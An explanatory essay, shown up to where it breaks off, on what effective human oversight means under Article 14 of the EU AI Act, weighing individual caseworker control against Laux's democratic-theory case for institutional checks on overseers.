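# Human oversight under Article 14 of the EU AI Act: individual control or a system of institutional checks

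## What Article 14 requires, and of whom

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires that people can effectively oversee AI systems the Act classes as high-risk for as long as those systems are in use. The Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, entered into force on 1 August 2024 and sorts AI systems by the harm they can do. It bans some practices outright (the European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists nine) and imposes few or no duties on most other systems. The high-risk systems in between are subject to heavy duties, including human oversight, though people disagree about what makes oversight effective.

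Suppose a city benefits office in the EU has bought a system that screens applications for sickness benefit and flags those with signs of fraud. Each flagged application is held until a caseworker reviews it. The caseworker either confirms the flag and sends the application to the fraud investigators, or rejects the flag and returns the application to the ordinary queue. The office has sent the caseworker on a training course, and the screen has a button for overriding the system. Has the office met its duty?

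Article 14 requires human oversight, and the caseworker has training and a button. But the caseworker may be confirming nearly every flag out of habit, or may have no time to open the files, and perhaps nobody else in the office would know. Whether that is a legal problem or just bad management depends on what the Act requires, and of whom.

### High-risk systems, providers and deployers

The European Commission's *Article 6* page sets out two ways an AI system can be classed as high-risk. The first applies if the system is a product, or a safety component of a product, under one of the EU laws listed in Annex I, and that product needs an assessment by an outside body before it goes on sale. AI in medical devices can qualify this way. The second depends on the field of use. Annex III lists eight areas, including biometrics, education, employment, law enforcement and migration. Point 5(a)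 of the annex, in Eduverse's *Classification of high-risk AI systems*, a copy of the amended text, covers systems that public authorities use to judge who is eligible for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them.

The benefits office's system falls under point 5(a). The European Commission's *Essential Services* page gives a nearly identical example, in which a system flags benefit applications that show irregularities or signs of fraud, and a caseworker then assesses the claim. The Commission treats the system as high-risk because the flag itself determines which applications face further scrutiny, delay, suspension or possible refusal. An honest applicant can lose weeks of income because of a flag that the caseworker eventually rejects.

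The office very probably cannot rely on the exemption in Article 6(3). It covers Annex III systems that pose no significant risk of harm, for instance because they only perform a narrow procedural task or prepare material for someone else's assessment. The Commission's examples include translation tools and tools that summarise medical reports for a case handler who must review the relevant information anyway. A fraud flag is different because it influences what happens to the application. The exemption also never covers a system that profiles people, and a system that rates applicants for likely fraud very probably does. Annex III's exception for detecting financial fraud applies only to credit scoring, in point 5(b), and there is no equivalent for public benefits.

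Nor does the caseworker's presence change the classification. On the draft guidelines, as the law firm Addleshaw Goddard summarises them, human involvement has no effect on whether a system is high-risk; it is something a high-risk system needs in order to comply. (The European Commission's *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* were open for comment as a draft until 23 July 2026, so the examples may change. Point 5(a) is in the Act itself.)

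The Act splits the duties for such a system mainly between the provider and the deployer. The provider is whoever builds an AI system or commissions one, and then markets it or brings it into use under their own name. The deployer is whoever uses the system under their own authority. Here the software company is the provider and the city is the deployer. A city that commissioned its own system and ran it under its own name would be both. Earlier drafts had "user" where the final text has "deployer", so older commentary often uses "user" as well.

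Article 3(8) of the Act defines an "operator" as a provider, product manufacturer, deployer, authorised representative, importer or distributor (marked-up version in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). In the example, the operators are the software company and the city. The caseworker would be an operator in the everyday sense of the person at a machine's controls, but not in the Act's sense. This report calls the caseworker an individual overseer, meaning the natural person whom the deployer assigns to watch the system and step in.

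### Article 14, paragraph by paragraph

The European Commission's *Article 14* page carries the consolidated text as of 27 July 2026, when the European Union's latest amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), took effect. The amendments changed much of the Act but did not change the wording of Article 14.

Paragraph 1 requires providers to design high-risk systems, with suitable interface tools, so that the systems "can be effectively overseen by natural persons" while in use. In law, a "natural person" is a human being rather than a company or an authority, so a second AI system that checks the first would not satisfy the paragraph by itself. The word "can" means that people must be able to oversee the system, but the paragraph alone does not oblige anybody at the benefits office to do so. The Act does not define "effectively", although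 the whole requirement seems to depend on it.

Under paragraph 2, human oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, particularly where those risks persist despite the Act's other requirements for high-risk systems, such as those on data quality and accuracy. Oversight is thus partly meant to catch errors that better engineering has failed to remove. The paragraph covers both use for the intended purpose and "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which the Act defines as use outside the intended purpose that may result from foreseeable human behaviour. It would seem to be such misuse if the software company sells its flags as grounds for a closer look and caseworkers come to treat them as findings of fraud.

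Paragraph 3 requires oversight measures to be commensurate with the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The provider may rely on either or both of two types. The first type is built into the system by the provider before sale, where technically feasible. For example, the confirm button could stay grey until the caseworker has opened the file. The second type is identified by the provider but put into practice by the deployer. For example, the city could limit how many flags one caseworker handles in a day. The provider identifies the measures in both cases, which is a little odd, because a software company may know almost nothing about how a given benefits office operates day to day.

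Paragraph 4 requires the provider to supply the system so that the people who oversee it can do five things, "as appropriate and proportionate".

The overseer must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, and to monitor it for anomalies, malfunctions and unexpected performance. For the caseworker, that would include knowing roughly how often flags are wrong, and perhaps for which kinds of application. It would also include noticing that flags from one district have doubled since last month.

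The overseer must be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what an automated system suggests. Article 14 singles out systems that give people information or recommendations, such as a fraud flag, to use in making decisions. The provider only has to make this awareness possible, and an overseer who is aware of the bias can still have it.

The next ability is to interpret the output correctly, with the help of whatever interpretation tools are available. If the system gives an application a score of 80, the caseworker needs to know whether this means an 80 percent chance of fraud or only that the application ranks near the top, because the two call for different treatment.

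The overseer must also be able to decide, in any particular situation, not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. The override button provides part of this power, which also includes setting the flag aside and assessing the application from scratch.

Last, the overseer must be able to intervene in the system's operation or halt it, through a stop button or something similar, so that it stops "in a safe state". What counts as safe is clearer for a robot arm than for fraud screening in a benefits office. When screening stops, applications could all go through unscreened or all wait. Either may hurt someone, and paragraph 4 does not specify which is safe. A city is also unlikely to let each caseworker switch off fraud screening for everybody. A manager would more likely hold that power, and the five abilities would then already be split between two people.

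Paragraph 5 adds a rule for remote biometric identification systems, which identify people at a distance by comparing, for example, their faces with a database. The deployer may not act on an identification unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national law may exempt uses in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if it considers the two-person requirement disproportionate. This exception covers many of the most worrying uses. Paragraph 5 does not apply to the benefits office, so it does not require a second caseworker to check each flag.

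### The deployer's staffing duty

Nearly everything so far concerns the provider. The city's own duty, as a deployer, is in Article 26(2). According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers must assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority" and the support they need. Article 26(3) leaves the deployer free to organise its own resources and activities when carrying out the oversight measures the provider has indicated.

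The amending regulation also left Article 26 unchanged, so the people who oversee high-risk systems must still be competent. It did weaken Article 4, which used to oblige providers and deployers to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. They must now only take measures to support the development of AI literacy, and need not guarantee any particular level in any individual.

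Training and a button look insufficient under Articles 14 and 26(2). Besides training, Article 26(2) requires that the caseworker have the competence training is meant to produce, the authority to reject a flag without having to fight a manager over it, and support, which presumably includes enough time. The button serves only part of one of the five abilities listed in Article 14(4). On any serious reading of the Act, the office must provide everything on both lists. The main disagreement is about whether a capable caseworker with authority, time and a well-designed screen is enough for effective oversight, or whether somebody must also check the caseworker.

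### In the loop and on the loop

Discussions of human oversight often describe a person as "in the loop" or "on the loop", phrases that do not occur in Article 14. A person is in the loop when the system's output has no effect until that person has acted on it, as when a clerk must sign each letter before it goes out. A person is on the loop when the system acts by itself while the person watches and can step in, as when a supervisor watches the letters go out and can stop the machine.

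Article 14 covers both. Overriding a particular output suits someone in the loop, while monitoring for anomalies and stopping the system if necessary suits someone on it. The caseworker in the example is in the loop only for the second half of the process. No application reaches the fraud investigators without a human decision, but the system has already selected whom to delay before the caseworker sees anything. When the system leaves an application unflagged, no caseworker reviews that decision.

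### When the duties apply

None of these duties binds the benefits office yet. Under the amended Article 113, the requirements for high-risk systems, including Articles 14 and 26, apply from 2 December 2027 to Annex III systems and from 2 August 2028 to AI in Annex I products. The original general date was 2 August 2026. EU lawmakers postponed it because technical standards, other guidance and the national enforcement authorities were behind schedule, and they concluded that keeping the old date would have raised compliance costs unjustifiably.

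Secondary sources differ on when the lawmakers adopted this change. The European Parliament adopted its position on 16 June 2026, and the Council decided on 29 June. The presidents of both institutions signed the regulation on 8 July, the date in its title. The Official Journal published it on 24 July, and it entered into force three days later.

The Act generally exempts high-risk systems that were already on the market or in service before the new duties begin, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. For systems intended for public authorities, this exemption is temporary, and providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The exemption covers a type and model of system, based on when the first unit went on the market or into service. A city that buys a product in 2029 that was first marketed in 2027 and hasn't changed since could therefore still have until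 August 2030 to comply.

By 2 August 2027 the Commission must specify where sectoral law on Annex I products already protects people at least as well as the Act does. In those areas it may limit the application of particular requirements, including Article 14. This power does not extend to systems that are high-risk only through Annex III, such as the benefits office's.

### Three answers to the benefits-office question

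If Article 14 requires control by an individual overseer, the office meets its duty when a competent caseworker with real authority can understand, override and stop the system.

Johann Laux drew the institutional reading from democratic theory in 2023. On this reading, caseworkers are as fallible as anyone else who holds power, and their oversight is effective only when rules, other people and other bodies check them in turn.

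Under a third position, approval before use, the city should have to show that the system and its human oversight work, and win public approval for both, before the system processes any applications.

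## The case for a competent individual with power to intervene

On the individual-overseer reading, a capable caseworker with real authority is enough, and nobody has to check the caseworker's work.

### Four arguments

The most obvious argument comes from the Act's text. Article 14 refers to "natural persons" and lists five abilities, all of which an individual exercises. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) treats the staffing duty in Article 26(2) as the Act's only explicit oversight obligation apart from the design rules for providers. If lawmakers had wanted a second person to check every high-risk decision, they could have said so, as they did for biometric identification.

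The list of five abilities that overseers must have shows that the role needs a capable person, but it is weaker evidence that a capable person is enough. The list may set only minimum conditions, and paragraph 1 still requires oversight to be effective. If capable people often oversee badly when nobody checks them, the list does not settle whether capability is enough. The plural "natural persons" also does not imply that one individual must have all five abilities.

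The argument from timing is better. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) distinguish people who watch a system in real time from people who review its logs every day or audit it every week. (Johann Laux also set out the institutional reading.) Only real-time overseers can change the decision in front of them, while later review changes how the system handles future cases. Suppose an audit in March finds that the fraud system wrongly flags people with two employers. The finding helps people who apply in April, but someone whose benefit stopped in January has already missed a rent payment.

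Somebody must be able to act in time, but it need not be a lone caseworker. On Baum and Laux's account, oversight depends on whether a person can intervene before the output takes effect, however long that takes. A second caseworker or a small panel could also do this, provided they saw the file before the office acted on it. Even the caseworker acts too late to prevent the initial hold on an application. Some faults are also hard to see from a single file. For example, if the system flags too many people in one district, each flag may still look reasonable.

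A further argument is that a named person can judge the individual case and answer for the result. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, note the hope that people are better than AI systems at judging unusual cases and weighing ethical considerations. For example, a caseworker may recognise that payments the system flagged as unexplained are from an applicant's sister, who is helping with the rent. A caseworker can also give reasons to the applicant and a manager, and people who expect to explain themselves may pay closer attention.

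Sterz and colleagues point out that overseers who must file a report every time they override the system may stop overriding it. An office that wants caseworkers to give reasons should probably ask for them when they confirm a flag as well as when they override one.

People also need a real choice if they are to be held responsible for what they chose. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) had 274 people monitor a simulated delivery drone through ten critical situations. An AI system left each participant six, four, two or only one action to choose from. Those with one action felt less responsible when the drone crashed, but there was no significant difference between having two, four or six. The participants were not trained overseers and nothing real was at stake, but the result is plausible. A caseworker whose manager reinstates every flag they reject is in much the same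 position as the participants with one action.

The last of the four arguments is that a list of abilities is practical, because engineers can design for it and inspectors can check it. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns Article 14 into numbered questions for employers, including who is responsible for oversight and whether overseers have received documentation or training on how the system works. According to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026), a draft European standard, prEN 18229-1, will also put the Act's rules on logging, transparency and human oversight into technical terms.

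*Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) objects that outsiders can observe only procedure, such as whether the office assigned and trained somebody, and that procedure is a poor proxy for a real ability to override. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, list better questions: what the person can see, when they can intervene, and whether intervening has any meaningful effect. An inspector could answer some of these by slipping known false flags into the queue and counting how many the caseworker rejects. That would be a much better test than reading training certificates. It would also be a check on the caseworker, which is what supporters of the institutional reading want.

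### Four conditions for an effective overseer

All four arguments rely on vague words like "competent" and "able". Sterz and colleagues, a team from psychology, law, philosophy and computer science, try to make these words more precise. They start from the purpose of oversight in Article 14(2), which is to reduce risk, and ask when a person can reliably do that. They conclude that an overseer is effective if and only if the overseer has causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions.

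Causal power means that the overseer can make a real difference to the system or its effects. How much power they need depends on the setting. Someone working beside a factory robot may need a stop button, while someone overseeing a tool that rates university applications may only need to be able to disregard a rating and report the problem to the provider. Sterz and colleagues do not count what they call pseudo-options as causal power, such as pressing a stop button that does not work or taking actions that nobody in the workplace takes into account.

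Epistemic access means knowing enough to see the risk and to know which action would reduce it. The caseworker does not have to understand the mathematics of the fraud model, but should know roughly what triggers a flag and what happens to an application after a rejection. Whether people with this knowledge notice bad outputs is an empirical question, and this report discusses the experiments later.

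Overseers have self-control if they can choose any of the options open to them and carry it out. They can lose self-control through exhaustion or alcohol, or because the job is so dull that a normal person's mind would wander.

To have fitting intentions, an overseer must want to reduce the risk and give other interests their proper weight. Sterz and colleagues give the example of someone who fails this condition, a racist who oversees a university admissions system and overrides it whenever it ranks people of colour highly. A milder case is an HR manager who must prevent unfairness and also invite only the best candidates. These duties conflict if correcting an unfair ranking requires inviting people who look weaker on paper.

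On this account, a person who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible, so an effective overseer is a morally responsible person with fitting intentions. Effectiveness comes in degrees, and in practice "effective" means effective enough for the setting. Sterz and colleagues leave open how much is enough, which a court would have to decide.

Most of these conditions fit the Act well. The powers to override and stop the system correspond to causal power and self-control, and understanding the system and interpreting its output correspond to epistemic access. Awareness of automation bias relates to epistemic access and self-control. But Sterz and colleagues acknowledge that fitting intentions have little direct equivalent in the legal text.

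That gap is awkward for the individual-overseer reading. A caseworker who dislikes migrants and confirms every flag against them may still fully understand the system, have the authority to reject flags and know about automation bias. Sterz and colleagues can call this oversight ineffective, but that conclusion is much harder to reach from the five abilities alone. Someone other than the caseworker would also have to discover that the oversight was failing.

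### How much organisation the reading already admits

The overseer has little control over several of these conditions. The employer sets the caseload, designs the job and decides whether one person must fill two conflicting roles. Sterz and colleagues count all of these among the factors that help or hinder oversight, so even an account centred on one person includes a lot about the workplace.

The newest version of the view is *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), which defines human oversight as deliberate human activity that aims to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system and intervene when professional judgment, established criteria or the law calls for it. The 20 authors, who include Laux, judge effectiveness by how much oversight reduces the likelihood and severity of harm.

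Oversight must be "deliberate" rather than incidental, so an organisation has to assign particular people to it, train them and give them a place in its structure. A caseworker who merely happens to sit between the system and the fraud investigators is not yet an overseer. Baum and Laux likewise deny that having to click "approve" on every decision makes someone an overseer if they exercise no real judgment.

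Gaube and colleagues also argue for at least three layers of oversight. In the real-time layer, someone corrects individual outputs before they cause harm. In the systemic layer, people look for patterns across many cases and can retrain the system or change how staff work with it. The compliance layer enforces legal and contractual obligations.

Their hiring example shows how this might work. An AI system rates recorded job interviews from 0 to 100 percent fit, but it makes more transcription errors when the audio is poor, especially for applicants whose first language is not English. The hiring manager checks each recording for such problems and can ignore the score. A technician watches whether ratings shift for particular groups, and a compliance officer assesses whether reported problems amount to unfairness. Both can stop the system. However, when Gaube and colleagues documented the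 hiring case, they found a risk that having two designated overseers would make it unclear who was responsible.

By this point, the defender of the individual-overseer reading has accepted that the organisation should provide time, training, reporting lines and even colleagues who watch the system as a whole. The remaining dispute is whether checks on the overseer are part of the oversight duty or only help to fulfil it.

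Gaube and colleagues write that oversight "often" works within distributed structures and that distribution "may often" be a key requirement, but they do not say that oversight fails without it. Baum and Laux suggest that when people both take part in a process and oversee it, as the caseworker does, an independent overseer at a higher level can make up for their lack of critical distance. This is design advice, and neither paper presents it as a ruling on what Article 14 requires.

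Suppose the benefits office has an excellent caseworker with plenty of time and full authority, whose work nobody reviews. The office complies under the individual-overseer reading but not under the institutional reading, even if the caseworker has never made a serious mistake.

### The moral crumple zone

The main objection in principle to relying on an individual is that the person nearest to an automated system can end up taking the blame when it fails, despite having had little control over it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) makes this argument in *Moral Crumple Zones*. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, whereas a moral crumple zone protects the system at the human's expense.

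One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Control-room staff shut off pumps that would have helped cool the reactor, and newspapers reported human error. The staff had made a bad mistake, but the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level in the steam generator tank, and the reading they relied on instead was wrong. Managers had also known for weeks about trouble with the clogged pipe where the accident began, but kept the reactor running.

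Elish's more recent case is the Uber test car that killed a woman in 2018 as she crossed an Arizona road with her bicycle. The software had failed to recognise her as a pedestrian, and the car's built-in automatic braking was off while Uber's software was driving. The safety driver was looking down, possibly at her phone. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) recounts that prosecutors charged the driver with negligent homicide.

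It is easy to imagine the same thing in the benefits office. A newspaper discovers that the city has held up hundreds of honest applications. The software company points to the override button and the city points to the training course. That leaves the caseworker, who had four minutes for each file and confirmed the flags. (Ben Green makes the harsher charge that oversight duties shield the managers who adopt flawed systems.)

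Elish does not claim that the human operator always takes the blame. When software errors caused the Therac-25 radiation machine to give patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, people blamed the machine and its manufacturer. She writes about how people perceive blame, mainly in the United States, not about who is legally liable.

Experiments give the worry some support. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which about 1,800 people read about errors by two-member teams handling bank loans. Participants gave the human 7 to 14 points more responsibility, out of 100, when the teammate was an AI system than when it was another person. This held even when they imagined themselves as the human. The scenarios were invented and left it unclear who had caused the error. Other research is mixed. *Blaming the Machine,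 Billing the Victim?* (2026) cites one study in which people blamed an automated driver less than its human co-driver when both erred, and another in which they blamed automated drivers more than human ones.

Defenders of the individual-overseer reading can reasonably reply that the crumple zone counts against offices that set up individual oversight badly, and perhaps not against individual oversight as such. On Sterz and colleagues' account, people are morally responsible only where they have causal power, epistemic access and self-control. A caseworker with four minutes for each file very probably lacks epistemic access, so it would be unfair to blame that caseworker for the delays. For the same reason, the oversight was never effective, and the city failed in its duty to provide support. An office that cannot give overseers the authority and support to match their responsibility should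 not give them that responsibility.

The reply gives a workable account of who deserves the blame, but the wrong person may still be blamed. Someone has to establish whether the caseworker had the time and authority to do the job, and the manager who set the caseload has an obvious interest in concluding that they did.

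## Why democratic theory builds distrust into institutions

The manager who has to judge their own caseload is a small example of an old political problem. People with power have interests of their own, and nobody can reliably tell in advance who will put those interests first. Designers of democratic institutions therefore try not to depend on any one person's honesty or competence.

Many courts use twelve citizens to decide whether a defendant is guilty, although using one would save money. The criminologist John Braithwaite (1998) explains the number as a form of distrust. Some jurors may be corruptible, and with twelve, anyone who wants to buy a verdict has to bribe several people instead of one. The court seats twelve at every such trial and does not have to suspect any particular juror, so jurors have little reason to feel insulted.

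Institutionalised distrust means building checks into an institution on the assumption that those who hold its powers may be incompetent or badly motivated. Braithwaite starts from the common experience that distrust sours friendships and workplaces. But the more people trust, the more chances others have to betray them. His solution is to build distrust into the structure of institutions so that people can safely trust each other in daily life. If two members of a sports club check the treasurer's books every year, the other members need not wonder about the club's money each time the treasurer buys a new car, and the treasurer need not live under suspicion.

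*Rethinking political distrust* (Bertsou, 2019) traces the idea of building distrust into institutions to James Madison, David Hume and Jeremy Bentham, and to the worry that officials will use their power for interests other than the community's. Warren, in *Democracy and Trust*, describes liberal democracy as growing out of distrust of traditional rulers and clergy, and observes that more democracy has meant more oversight of authorities and less trust in them. The Polish sociologist Piotr Sztompka, by contrast, argues that good checks tend to go with more trust.

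### Sztompka's two paradoxes

Sztompka (1997), in *Trust, distrust and the paradox of democracy*, names three influences on how much people trust their fellow citizens and institutions: how trustworthy they judge the other party to be, how trusting their upbringing has made them in general, and how strong a "culture of trust" their society has. A culture of trust is a set of shared expectations, built up from experience, that encourage people to trust.

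Sztompka defines trust as a bet on what other people will do when one cannot control them, according to *Доверие*, Natalia Freik's (2002) detailed Russian summary of his 1999 book. A patient who agrees to an operation is betting on the surgeon. Distrust is a bet that one will be harmed, and people who make it take precautions. A culture of trust is more likely to develop where people who trust others are usually proved right. Sztompka thinks this happens more often where rules are coherent, social life is stable and familiar, organisations are open about what they do, and people in power have to answer for their actions.

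Democracy is supposed to help with several of these conditions, above all the last. In a 2000 version of the theory, Sztompka lists twelve democratic principles that build in distrust (the 1999 book had ten). The demand for legitimacy requires rulers to justify their power. Regular elections and fixed terms guard against rulers who want to stay in office. Majority votes and collective decisions, such as a jury's, prevent one person from deciding alone. Dividing powers and limiting each institution's remit makes it harder for any one institution to take over the others.

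Other principles concern the law. Independent courts and the rule of law protect people from officials who would favour their friends, and constitutional review lets judges overrule lawmakers who abuse a majority. Litigation lets people press claims against anyone who has wronged them, including the state. Due process restrains the police and the courts, which may be careless or biased. Civic rights entitle people to things that a government might not grant voluntarily. Law enforcement applies the same distrust to ordinary citizens, some of whom will break the rules. Universalism and fairness require officials to treat everyone by the same standards, and open communication allows journalists and critics to contradict the official account. Johann Laux later condensed the twelve principles into six for people who oversee AI systems.

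Distrust may not explain all of this. Civic rights also express respect for people, and a country of perfectly honest politicians would still need elections, because honest people disagree about what to do. But the details of most of these principles, such as fixed terms, are hard to explain without supposing that somebody might abuse power or make a serious mistake.

Sztompka's first paradox is that democracy breeds trust by institutionalising distrust. Checks make it safer to trust an official, because a court can undo the damage and the possibility of court review gives the official more reason to behave well. According to Freik's summary of the argument, the reverse happens in autocracies. Rulers demand unconditional trust in themselves or in the system, control information and punish anyone who fails to show that trust. Citizens respond with cynicism, and distrust becomes pervasive.

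His second paradox is that democratic checks do most for trust when officials keep them available but use them sparingly, and only after significant breaches. Freik describes two self-reinforcing loops. If officials constantly use inspections and penalties, citizens conclude that something is wrong with the system or that the authorities distrust them. They become more distrustful, which seems to justify still more control. If officials step in rarely and effectively, citizens learn that breaches are uncommon and that officials correct them.

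The evidence that checks produce trust is much less developed than the theory. Sztompka's own case is Poland, where he found that trust collapsed after the disappointments of the early reforms and recovered from the mid-1990s. During the recovery, Poland adopted a new constitution and changed governments through elections. But its economy also grew, living standards changed, a new generation grew up, and membership of Western alliances became a realistic prospect, so nobody can tell from this one case how much the checks contributed.

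Comparisons between countries support the theory less well. Warren reports Ronald Inglehart's analysis of surveys from 41 countries in the 1990s, which found that democratic institutions played no important role in causing trust between people. Economic development and security were much more closely related to it. In *Worrying about Trust*, Sztompka (2007) himself noted that trust in governments and state institutions had been falling while democracy spread, in old democracies as well as new ones. He includes weak courts and auditing agencies among many possible causes, but calls the whole list ad hoc.

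The insurance argument could still hold, because checks could make it more reasonable to trust officials even if citizens did not notice or had other grievances. Sztompka's case that checks make trust reasonable is stronger than his case that they make people more trusting.

### Trust and trustworthiness

Discussions of trust often confuse trust with trustworthiness. Suppose that an applicant reads about a scandal at the benefits office and starts to distrust it. The distrust is the applicant's attitude, but whether the office is trustworthy depends on how competently and honestly its staff handle applications, which the applicant may know nothing about. The office's popularity therefore doesn't establish whether it is trustworthy. Trust is well placed when the office deserves it and the applicant has some reason to think so.

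Some theorists doubt that citizens can have such reasons. In Warren's account of the debate, Russell Hardin argues that citizens cannot know the motives of officials in hundreds of agencies, so they can depend on a government but not trust it. Claus Offe replies that people can know what an institution is for, and whether those who work in it treat its rules as binding. If Hardin is right, the benefits office should concentrate on being reliable and worry less about whether people trust it. Offe and Warren would probably want it to pursue both reliability and trust. Warren points out that warranted trust saves citizens time, so they can focus on matters where they have good reason to be suspicious.

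Bertsou distinguishes liberal distrust from political distrust. Liberal distrust is the general wariness about power that leads people to design safeguards. Political distrust is a citizen's negative attitude towards the government or its institutions, based on a judgment that they are incompetent or unethical, or have conflicting interests. Bertsou argues that theorists who call distrust good for democracy usually mean the liberal kind, and that it is a mistake to extend their praise to the distrust of angry or alienated voters. Once the safeguards exist and work, a democracy needs its citizens to trust it. If they still do not, they either think badly of the people in charge and the results, or think the safeguards are failing.

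She takes seriously the objection that distrust can be justified. Groups that face unjust laws may have good reason to distrust the authorities, and their protests may improve those laws. But she points out that distrusting someone untrustworthy helps a community only if people can replace or reform whoever they distrust. A buyer who distrusts one car dealer can go to another, but someone who needs sickness benefit usually has only one office to apply to, so distrusting it will not help them get their claim paid.

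Citizens' satisfaction is therefore poor evidence that checks work well. According to In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI*, a growing number of studies find that people are more comfortable with AI-based decisions when a human is involved, but evidence that the human reduces the risks remains limited. In the article's hypothetical hospital, doctors approve treatment plans drawn up by an AI tool. Patients may trust the plans more because a doctor has approved them, even if the approval has not improved any of them.

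These studies concern adding a person to an AI system, not adding a second person or body to check the first, so they bear only indirectly on Sztompka's theory. But people probably cannot easily tell an effective audit from an ineffective one, since they apparently cannot make that distinction with a doctor's signature. A good test would vary both whether the check works and whether people can see it, and would measure errors as well as trust.

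### What checking can cost

Even checks that people can see and believe in may do harm. The accounting scholar Michael Power used the phrase "audit explosion" for the spread of auditing from company accounts to organisations such as schools and hospitals. In *The Audit Society* (1997), he worries that checking turns into ritual. An auditor can more easily confirm that an organisation has a system of controls than find out whether its work is any good, and the organisation learns to produce whatever the auditor can confirm. The benefits office could require caseworkers to sign a form for every file saying that they had considered the evidence. An auditor could then find every form in place even if nobody had reread any of the applications.

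In *Without Trust We Cannot Stand*, excerpts from her BBC Reith Lectures, the philosopher Onora O'Neill (2002) takes up Power's phrase and adds that such regimes can damage the work itself. Regulators choose indicators that are easy to measure, which gives professionals a reason to serve the indicators. Schools pick the exam board with the easier paper, and hospitals can shorten their waiting lists by favouring certain procedures over more urgent ones. Doctors spend time on records instead of listening to patients, partly to protect themselves against far-fetched complaints. O'Neill thinks that professionals end up answering to regulators and funders rather than to the public, the supposed beneficiary.

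She also suggests, cautiously, that the rise in reported mistrust over the same years is a sign that the new accountability is the wrong sort. This is the weakest part of her case, because she argues in the same lectures that polls are a bad guide to whom people trust. People who say in polls that they distrust the police still call them when there is trouble. Her examples of perverse incentives are much more persuasive and do not depend on public attitudes.

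O'Neill still supports accountability, in a form she calls intelligent accountability. It would leave professionals some room to govern themselves and have them explain their work to independent people with enough time and experience to judge it. A defender of institutional checks can accept nearly all of this, because a colleague who rereads twenty of a caseworker's files and discusses them is a check, and a much better one than a count of files closed per day.

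O'Neill's point about who guards the guardians is harder to answer. If caseworkers need checking, so do the people who check them, and she thinks that at some point people have to trust someone. Defenders can reply that the chain of checkers need not be endless, because two bodies can check each other, as courts and parliaments do. That helps as long as the two bodies do not collude or miss the same problems. Institutionalised distrust is meant only to reduce how much people have to trust any one body, and mutual checks can do that.

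Another objection is that people who feel distrusted may put in less effort. *The Hidden Costs of Control* (Kosfeld and Falk, 2006) tested this with a two-player game. The agent has 120 points and decides how many to give up for the principal, who receives double that amount. Before the agent decides, the principal can either require a minimum, set at 5, 10 or 20 points depending on the version of the game, or leave the agent free to choose. An entirely selfish agent gives as little as the rules allow, so requiring a minimum seems to protect the principal with no drawback.

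Most agents gave less when the principal set a minimum. Most of those who reacted badly said they saw it as a signal of distrust. Suppose the minimum is 10. An agent who would otherwise have given 30 points might take offence and give 12, which lowers the principal's earnings by 36. An agent who would have given nothing now has to give 10, which raises the principal's earnings by 20. Whether control benefits the principal overall depends on how many agents of each sort there are and on how high the minimum is. In the experiment, the principal's earnings did not consistently rise or fall as control became stricter.

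*Hidden Costs of Control* (Ploner, Schmelz and Ziegelmeyer, 2010) later repeated the versions with low and medium minimums three times, with 364 students in all. The results largely conflicted with the original ones, and the hidden costs were mostly small. The players in all these experiments were also dividing points in a laboratory, whereas a caseworker has colleagues, a career and applicants to think about. The experiments are a reason to expect that some people will resent a check, but they don't justify a confident prediction that caseworkers will do worse work because somebody reviews it.

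### Can checks stay in reserve?

Sztompka might answer all these critics by saying that they describe democracies that use their checks too much. This answer fits O'Neill best, because the constant recording and ranking she criticizes is very close to the overactive control that he thinks breeds distrust. But she also objects to the quality of the checks, and using a bad indicator less often does not improve it.

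This is a poor answer to Power, because a procedure that nobody uses is, if anything, easier to turn into paperwork. Somebody has to test a check occasionally to know that it still works.

In Kosfeld and Falk's game, an agent who was going to give 30 points resents a minimum of 10, even though it doesn't restrict him. A check may therefore do harm even when it never has to stop anyone. The jury suggests a better reply, because the court seats twelve jurors whoever they are, whereas in the game a particular principal chooses whether to control a particular agent. People probably resent a general rule less, since it is less of an accusation. An office that wants to review caseworkers' decisions should therefore review everyone's, including the manager's, and start before anyone is under suspicion.

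The theory and the experiment also concern different people. Sztompka asks whether citizens trust those who hold power, while Kosfeld and Falk measured how the person under control behaves. Both could be right about the same office, where applicants might feel reassured that a second person reviews fraud decisions and the caseworkers might hate it.

A more basic difficulty is that several of Sztompka's twelve principles apply all the time, not only after a breach of trust. Elections take place on schedule even when the government has done nothing wrong, and courts use twelve jurors rather than one even when there has been no bribery scandal. Prosecutions and lawsuits, by contrast, usually begin after somebody has noticed a breach. Club members will soon find out if their treasurer empties the account. But if a caseworker wrongly confirms a fraud flag, the applicant may know only that the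 money is late, and perhaps nobody else will ever open the file, so an office that acted only on visible breaches might never act.

Somebody has to check routinely for errors of this kind, though not necessarily in every file. A small random sample might be enough to find out whether caseworkers are making mistakes, and the office could keep harsher measures, such as taking someone off the work, for serious failures. Braithwaite's regulatory pyramid has much the same structure. The regulator starts with persuasion, which covers most cases, and moves up to penalties only when persuasion fails.

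## Laux's proposal: six checks on the overseers

An office that samples its caseworkers' files must still decide who does the sampling and who checks the samplers. Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, proposes a fuller set of checks by condensing Sztompka's twelve democratic principles into six.

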